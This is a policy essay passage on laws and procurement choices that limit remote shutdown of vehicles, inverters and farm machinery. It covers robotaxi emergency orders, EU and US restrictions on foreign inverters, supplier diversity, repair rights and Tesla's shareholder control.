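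#### Lenders and electricity suppliers

Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted with variations, lets a lender disable a defaulting borrower's business equipment without going to court, provided that the lender doesn't breach the peace. The section sets no notice period, so a lender could disable a haulier's truck without warning unless the contract or another law gave the haulier more protection.

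California gives some car buyers more protection. A dealer that lends to its own customers and fits starter-interrupt devices must tell buyers about the device at the sale. It must warn them at least five days before disabling the car if they pay weekly, or ten days otherwise, and again at least 48 hours before. For at least 24 hours after the car is disabled, the buyer must be able to start it in an emergency. Any law on remote immobilisation for debt should require a similar emergency restart, because a person who has missed payments may still need to reach a hospital.

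In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting off their service. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, it had held that the Constitution imposed no such duty on a private utility, even one with a monopoly. Customers of private utilities rely on state rules instead. Riders of a private robotaxi company would be in the same position, so a legislature that wants them to have notice and an appeal has to write both into law.

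Some people need protection from disconnection altogether. British suppliers, for example, must not knowingly disconnect a pensioner who lives alone during the winter months.

#### Transport

In English and American law, a common carrier is a business that offers transport to the public. It must generally take any passenger who pays and behaves, if it has room. This duty could help a protester more than many anti-discrimination laws, which typically list grounds such as race and disability but often omit political opinion. It can be disputed whether a robotaxi company is a common carrier, but a legislature can settle that in one sentence. The company should still be able to refuse someone who has damaged its cars, as long as it gives the reason in writing and lets that person contest it.

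Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts less emphasis on instant orders. It makes one company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself and requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody on board in charge. Ministers can suspend a vehicle's authorisation, normally after hearing from the company, and can fine companies that break the rules. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. A taxi-like automated service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives a city some influence before the service starts.

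The Act also lets ministers make traffic authorities supply digital details of road closures. An authority would first close a street under ordinary traffic law, which binds human drivers as well, and driverless cars would receive the closure data. This process leaves a record and makes it harder to single out one fleet. It is too slow for a fire, so Britain will still need some arrangement like California's hotline. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

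### A checklist for a shutdown law

A legislator can check a draft against these points. The time limits are suggestions for driverless cars:

1. Name the offices that may give an order, and send every order through a dispatch centre that verifies the sender. An officer in the street can still ask for one by radio.
2. Allow an emergency order only against a present danger that the machines would worsen or drive into. State that a lawful assembly is not in itself an emergency.
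3. Limit the order to the smallest area that deals with the danger. Require a court order to deny service to a named person at the government's request.
4. Make the first order expire after two hours. Let a senior official renew it with a written reason, and require a judge's approval beyond 24 hours. A judge could approve a whole week for a wildfire.
5. Tell riders immediately that an official has closed the area, when it should reopen and where they can find a car.
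6. Record the sender, reason, place, time and number of machines affected, and publish the entry within a month. Treat a request that a company follows voluntarily as an order.
7. Let riders, residents and organisers appeal as well as the company. Someone outside the agency that gave the order should decide, within a day if the order is still in force.
8. Penalise companies that ignore a valid order and officials who knowingly give an improper one. Protect employees who refuse an order that lacks the required form.
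9. Keep a way for people to reach medical care during the shutdown.
10. Make the company record its own closures and the reasons for them in the same log.

Cutting off electricity or a phone network usually does more harm than closing a street, so a judge should rule on such an order before it is carried out, unless waiting would endanger life or the grid.

### Testing it on a burning building and a lawful march

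| | Burning building | Lawful march |
|---|---|---|
| Who closes the street | A dispatcher, when the fire crew asks | The city's traffic office, days ahead |
| Reason | Cars could block engines or run over hoses | Marchers will fill the road |
| Legal basis | Emergency order | Ordinary street closure |
| Area and time | Two blocks for two hours | The route, until the march has passed |
| Vehicles affected | Driverless cars at once, other traffic as police arrive | All traffic except emergency vehicles |
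| What riders learn | A message in the app straight away | Published pick-up points before the day |
| Chance to object | Afterwards, or during a renewal | Before the march |

The checklist doesn't slow the fire crew, because nobody needs a judge or a second signature for the first two hours. Section 38751 works just as well for the fire. In the case of the march, the section's definition of emergency should rule out an order, but the section provides no record that would let anyone discover a breach. Cities don't need the emergency power for planned events, since another section of California's Vehicle Code lets them close streets for parades and celebrations.

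If a parked car caught fire halfway along the march route, the dispatcher could close that block for half an hour but could not use the fire as a reason to close every pick-up point within a mile.

A spontaneous march is harder to legislate for. San Francisco police report that driverless cars sometimes pull around officers who are trying to close a lane, so police might reasonably keep these cars out of the crowd while letting a taxi driver edge past. The closed area should move with the crowd and extend no farther than walking distance from it. If an order bars driverless cars from a whole district while ordinary taxis still drive in freely, an appeal body should suspect that its purpose is to keep people away.

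### When the government ignores the law

A shutdown law restrains a government only if courts, police and officials are willing to enforce it. Punishing officials in Zhengzhou, for example, did not end the red health codes. A government with a compliant parliament can also change the law before it orders a shutdown. Vodafone said in January 2011 that Egyptian law entitled the authorities to order the network shutdown and required the company to comply. A badly written law can therefore make abuse easier by giving companies a legal reason to obey.

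Officials can also pressure a company without issuing a formal order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials must not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Whoever sues has to prove the pressure, which is difficult if it was applied by phone and the company wants to stay on good terms with its regulator.

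The law can still help the people who receive the order. If every valid order must carry a case number, a reason and an expiry time, an engineer can tell that an order without them is invalid and has a safe reason to refuse it. Prosecutors may also be able to use the records to convict someone after a change of government. The law can also require technical limits that may work even when officials break the law, such as cars that reject any closure without the dispatch centre's signature.

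A future government will inherit any remote control that today's law makes companies build. California needed a way to stop a driverless car in front of a fire engine, and there may be no good alternative to the remote control it chose. A legislature considering the same requirement for private cars, tractors or home batteries should first ask whether a switch on the machine would be enough.

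## Reducing dependence on one supplier or owner

A shutdown law limits how a controller uses its power. Buyers, legislators and shareholders can also change who the controller is, or how much any one controller can reach, though each of their main options leaves some control in place.

| Choice | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a supplier | Who makes and updates new equipment | Installed equipment, and the replacement supplier's control |
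| Forbid its remote access | Who can send commands to equipment that stays in use | Code already in the equipment, and the access of whoever takes over |
| Buy from several suppliers | How much one of them can stop | Anything the suppliers share |
| Require equipment to work with other makers' systems | How easily an owner can change the company that runs it | Usually the maker's software updates |
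| Give owners repair rights | Who can diagnose and restart a machine | Remote commands |
| Limit ownership and votes | Who can dismiss the people in charge | The command path itself |

### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

#### The European Union

In April 2026 the European Commission issued guidance that bars EU funding for projects using inverters from "high-risk" suppliers. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) reports that the countries concerned are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major source of inverters. Companies can still use Chinese inverters in projects that receive no EU funding.

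According to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, projects already planned for the EU grid could keep these inverters if the Commission was notified of the projects by 1 May and received them for decision before 1 November. Pandiello (2026), in *EU ban on Chinese inverters driven by cybersecurity, dependency risks*, gives the first date as 15 May. Both deadlines have passed, so other grid projects need a different supplier or an exemption, which the Commission may grant if switching would delay the project by more than a year. Projects outside the EU with no link to its grid have until 15 April 2027.

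Projects with signed financing apparently don't have to replace their inverters. But the law firm CMS warns in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* that the restriction may apply to them if they later refinance with EU-backed money.

The Commission's proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, published on 20 January 2026, would reach further. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the Commission could designate countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers under their control as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public contracts and standard-setting. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* says that the framework would cover 18 critical sectors and require mobile networks to remove high-risk suppliers. In other sectors,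 the Commission would have to adopt a further measure, with its own phase-out period, before operators had to remove equipment such as inverters.

EU governments have since weakened the plan. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records their doubts about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the governments dropped country designations in late November because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026).

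Judging companies one at a time directs attention to what each supplier can do, but it is easier to evade because a banned maker's hardware can return under another brand. The revision is not yet law. Under a provisional timetable that Tar and Newman (2026) reported in April, a committee of the European Parliament would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March.

In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bars suppliers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law has applied to new installations since May 2025, and existing ones had until May 2026 to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if the manufacturers can no longer control them remotely. The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out home systems. According to PV Tech, the government chose it to avoid annoying climate-conscious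 voters in an election year.

#### The United States

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bars new cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or external communication. The software ban began with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell such cars even if they build them in America. The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which excludes buses like Oslo's Yutong.

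On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-produced inverters on its Covered List, which keeps new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale. The government's reasons included the risk that foreign firms could switch the inverters off. The same notice listed foreign-made advanced robots, defined as mobile, networked machines, and this definition probably covers many warehouse robots.

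The inverter listing applies regardless of the maker's nationality, so it affects German-made inverters as well as Chinese ones. On 20 August the FCC narrowed the listing to grid-connected inverters that have, or can accept, a remote connection, and exempted those that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit. Makers of models still covered can apply for conditional approval.

*Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that models authorised before the listing may stay on sale and that their makers may still send updates that protect consumers. Allowing these updates is sensible, because unpatched inverters would be easier to attack, but it also keeps the makers' update channel open.

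An inverter can also count as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost. That test doesn't cover who runs the server that controls the inverter.

### The case for exclusion and the case against

A Commission official quoted by Pandiello gave two reasons for the funding limit: the Commission had evidence that inverters from high-risk countries could be used to disrupt the grid, and China's dominance of production threatened the security of supply. Erika Langerova, an energy researcher in Prague, told PV Tech that keeping high-risk suppliers out of grid control was "basic risk management, not protectionism". It also costs less to avoid depending on a supplier than to end that dependence later.

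#### Equipment already in place

In *The real cybersecurity debate around chinese inverters is only just beginning*, Uri Sadot, who founded a solar security company, makes the fullest case against relying on exclusion. Sadot points out that even an immediate import ban would leave Chinese-made inverters running across Europe for years, and puts their capacity at more than 300 GW, well above other estimates. Inverters normally last 8 to 12 years, according to ESMC's *Proposed amendments to the CSA2*, so a complete ban on new Chinese-made inverters would take about a decade to clear the existing ones from the grid.

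The funding limit will reduce dependence much less. The analyst Cormac Gilligan estimates in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) that it affects about 20% of projects. Europe needs around 60 GW of new inverters a year, and Chinese makers supply more than 80% of its solar inverters. If the affected projects also account for 20% of capacity and would have used Chinese inverters as often as the rest, the limit shifts about 10 GW a year to other makers and leaves Chinese makers with nearly 40 GW.

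Most of the affected projects are large solar plants, so the limit does the least for rooftop systems, where manufacturers most often have direct access. But it does prevent high-risk suppliers from writing the updates for some large new plants.

#### Intruders

Sadot also argues that attackers don't need a Chinese inverter. In December 2025, attackers got into 30 Polish solar plants through flaws in virtual private network equipment, and a 2023 disruption in Denmark began with gateways made by the Taiwanese company Zyxel. Western inverters have relied heavily on Chinese modems and processors.

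These attacks are good evidence that a plant with approved inverters still needs secure remote access. They are weaker evidence against excluding suppliers, because the Commission also worries about a supplier acting on its own government's orders. Such a supplier doesn't have to break in, so a buyer has to guard against it as well as against outside attackers.

#### Cost

Gilligan gives the most useful cost estimate, that inverters from European makers might cost 10% to 20% more. Inverters are a small part of a solar project's total cost. If they made up 8% of it, for example, a 20% increase in their price would raise the total by 1.6%. The 10–20% figure in Sadot's article is the share of European solar financing affected by the restriction, not the increase in price.

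Delay may matter more than price. Jan Krčmář of the Czech Solar Association told S&P Global that European inverter makers lack local offices and service centres in some countries. Czech developers might have to change designs as well as suppliers, which could slow solar growth in the short to medium term. Europe's factories can probably meet the extra demand from this limit, since Gilligan thinks more than 50 GW of their annual capacity could serve European buyers. A ban on all Chinese inverters would be much harder to cope with.

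### A domestic supplier can hold the same control

Western makers such as SMA and SolarEdge can switch off thousands of homes' inverters, just as Chinese makers can, so replacing a Chinese maker with a European one doesn't remove that ability. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* recommends keeping control of relevant solar systems within the EU or in places with equivalent security.

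Using a European supplier would let European courts order the company to restore a service and regulators inspect its servers. A hostile foreign government would also find it harder to compel the company, but the company's own government could do so more easily. A domestic supplier is therefore the better choice for someone worried about a foreign attack, but it might not make a protester any safer from the police at home.

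Markéta Gregorová, who leads the European Parliament's work on the Cybersecurity Act revision, supports excluding high-risk suppliers. But at a hearing summarised in the EESC's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), she said that good rules protect people from potential corporate misconduct. Buyers should therefore demand the same technical limits of domestic suppliers as of foreign ones.

### When several suppliers help

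Dividing a city's robotaxis among several companies can make a total shutdown much less likely, though it makes partial shutdowns more likely. Suppose that one company runs all the robotaxis, and that there is a 10% chance it would obey an abusive order to stop them. If four companies of equal size run them instead, and each independently has the same 10% chance of obeying, the chance that all four obey is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one obeys rises to $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. But if only one does, the city loses a quarter of its cars, and the other three companies can carry some of the stranded passengers.

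Using four companies instead of one helps only if they are independent of each other. If all four rent servers from one cloud provider, and there is a 10% chance that the provider will cut them off, the chance of losing every car is at least 10%. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and competing airlines had to cancel flights on the same day.

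Other shared parts cause the same problem:

- Operators that use the same map supplier will all avoid a street that it marks as closed.
- A flaw in a common chip or modem can let an intruder into several makers' vehicles.
- Two brands can contain one company's hardware and software, as Sol-Ark's inverters contain Deye's.
- A legal order can bind every operator, as San Francisco's Fleet Week geofence bound both Waymo and Zoox.

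The PV Tech article *EU’s delayed cybersecurity review could have big implications for solar* describes a proposal to certify cloud services for European infrastructure only if they are based in the EU. That could reduce American control, but several operators could still depend on one European provider.

On a large grid, adding suppliers may not be enough. When solar is running at 60% of full output, a maker that can remotely control more than 5 GW of capacity could switch off more than Europe's 3 GW reserve. If makers can control 70% of the solar capacity that Europe had in 2024, keeping each one below 5 GW would take nearly 50 makers of equal size. Dividing control is more realistic. A regulator could require each maker to run different countries' inverters from separate servers, with separate keys and staff, or to hand commands to local operators.

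Diversity also costs money. A bus company with four makes of bus needs four sets of spare parts, tools and training, gets smaller discounts, and has more software to check. The draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU require diversity anyway in some cases. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* lists diversity of supply among the possible measures, along with outside audits, and gives the maximum fine as 7% of an operator's worldwide turnover.

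### Changing the operator and repairing the machine

A company has less power over a machine's owner if the owner can move the machine to another company's server. Many public car chargers allow this through the Open Charge Point Protocol, a common set of messages between chargers and the servers that manage them. The owner can change which company sends the daily commands, but the charger's maker usually still writes the software. A common interface also needs good security, because an attacker may be able to use one weakness against many makes. Driverless taxis have no equivalent, so a city can't move Waymo's cars to Zoox's servers.

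Repair rights help most when a machine won't start and only its maker has the software to find out why, as with the Newag trains. In the leading American dispute, the Federal Trade Commission, which is the US competition regulator, and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025. They alleged that Deere gave the full version of its repair software only to its dealers, so farmers had to pay dealers' prices and wait for dealers' technicians during harvest. Deere denied breaking the law.

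Farmers had already brought their own class action. In April 2026 Deere agreed to settle it for $99 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and to make the digital tools for diagnosing and repairing large farm machines available for 10 years. The settlement did not resolve the government's case.

These tools let a farmer or independent mechanic fix faults that once required a dealer. They don't stop the manufacturer from locking a tractor remotely, and 10 years is short for a machine that may work for 30. Manufacturers object that repair software can help people defeat emissions and safety controls, and a tool that clears a lock could help a thief. These are reasons to check who owns a machine before unlocking it and to record each use of the tool, but not to reserve all repairs for dealers.

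### Tesla and the "robot army"

A company's owners choose who can give orders at the start of its command paths. On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked whether shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army". Tesla was developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Musk said he would not feel comfortable building such an army without at least a "strong influence" over it.

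On 6 November, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk shares worth up to about $1 trillion, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favour. He would earn the shares in stages if Tesla met targets that include a market value of $8.5 trillion, a million robots delivered and a million robotaxis in service. Musk had about 15% of the votes at the time, and the full award could raise his share to around 25% or more.

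Those votes would affect how easily others could remove a chief executive who held them. They would not give him command of the robots, since a chief executive can direct a company's machines without owning any shares. If 80% of all shares are voted, opponents need more than 40% of the total to win. They would need about 62% of the other shares voted if he held 15% of the total, and about 73% if he held 25%.

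Supporters of strong founder control argue that robots need years of spending before they earn anything, and that a founder who fears dismissal may abandon the project or take it elsewhere. Tesla's board warned that Musk might leave if shareholders rejected the plan. Strong founder control also makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the machines. Musk said he wanted enough votes for influence but not so many that shareholders could never dismiss him.

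Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the plan because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors, also recommended rejecting it. These objections mostly concern investors' money. The public has a different reason to worry, because people whom robots might be used against have no vote at Tesla unless they own shares. Musk's reported order to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson shows how much can depend on one owner's judgement.

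The critics have the better case if the machines become able to use force or replace police, which is the situation Forethought warns about. But smaller investors are an unreliable check too, since they seldom dismiss a chief executive who makes them money. A limit on votes would help only if combined with limits on commands to the machines, such as requiring approval from key holders whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

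Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer generally needs government approval before its stake passes 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in sensitive fields, including energy, transport and advanced robotics. A legislature could apply a similar threshold to shareholders in companies that run large autonomous fleets, including founders who reach it by receiving shares as pay.

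### A procurement checklist

Several of these points draw on CMS's advice to investors in solar projects, but they suit vehicles and freight equipment as well:

1. Find out who ultimately owns and controls the maker, the company that runs the servers and anyone who writes or delivers updates. A brand name is not enough.
2. Add up how many vehicles or megawatts each of them could stop, and count rebranded equipment under its real maker. Set a maximum that your substitutes or reserves could cover.
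3. Ask every bidder which cloud, map, mobile network and main chips it uses. Treat bidders that share one as a single supplier for that risk.
4. List the governments that can give each supplier a binding order, including your own.
5. Keep remote control off by default, and require a record of each time someone uses it.
6. Move one machine to another company's server before you pay for the rest.
7. Secure repair tools, manuals and spare parts for the whole life of the equipment. An independent workshop should be able to use them, even if the supplier goes bankrupt.
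8. Include a right to substitute another supplier's equipment. Agree who pays if a new restriction makes a supplier ineligible between signing and delivery.
9. Require notice if the supplier changes hands or one person's votes pass an agreed share, with a right to leave the contract.
10. Get a price for replacing the equipment early, and compare it with the cost of blocking the supplier's remote access.
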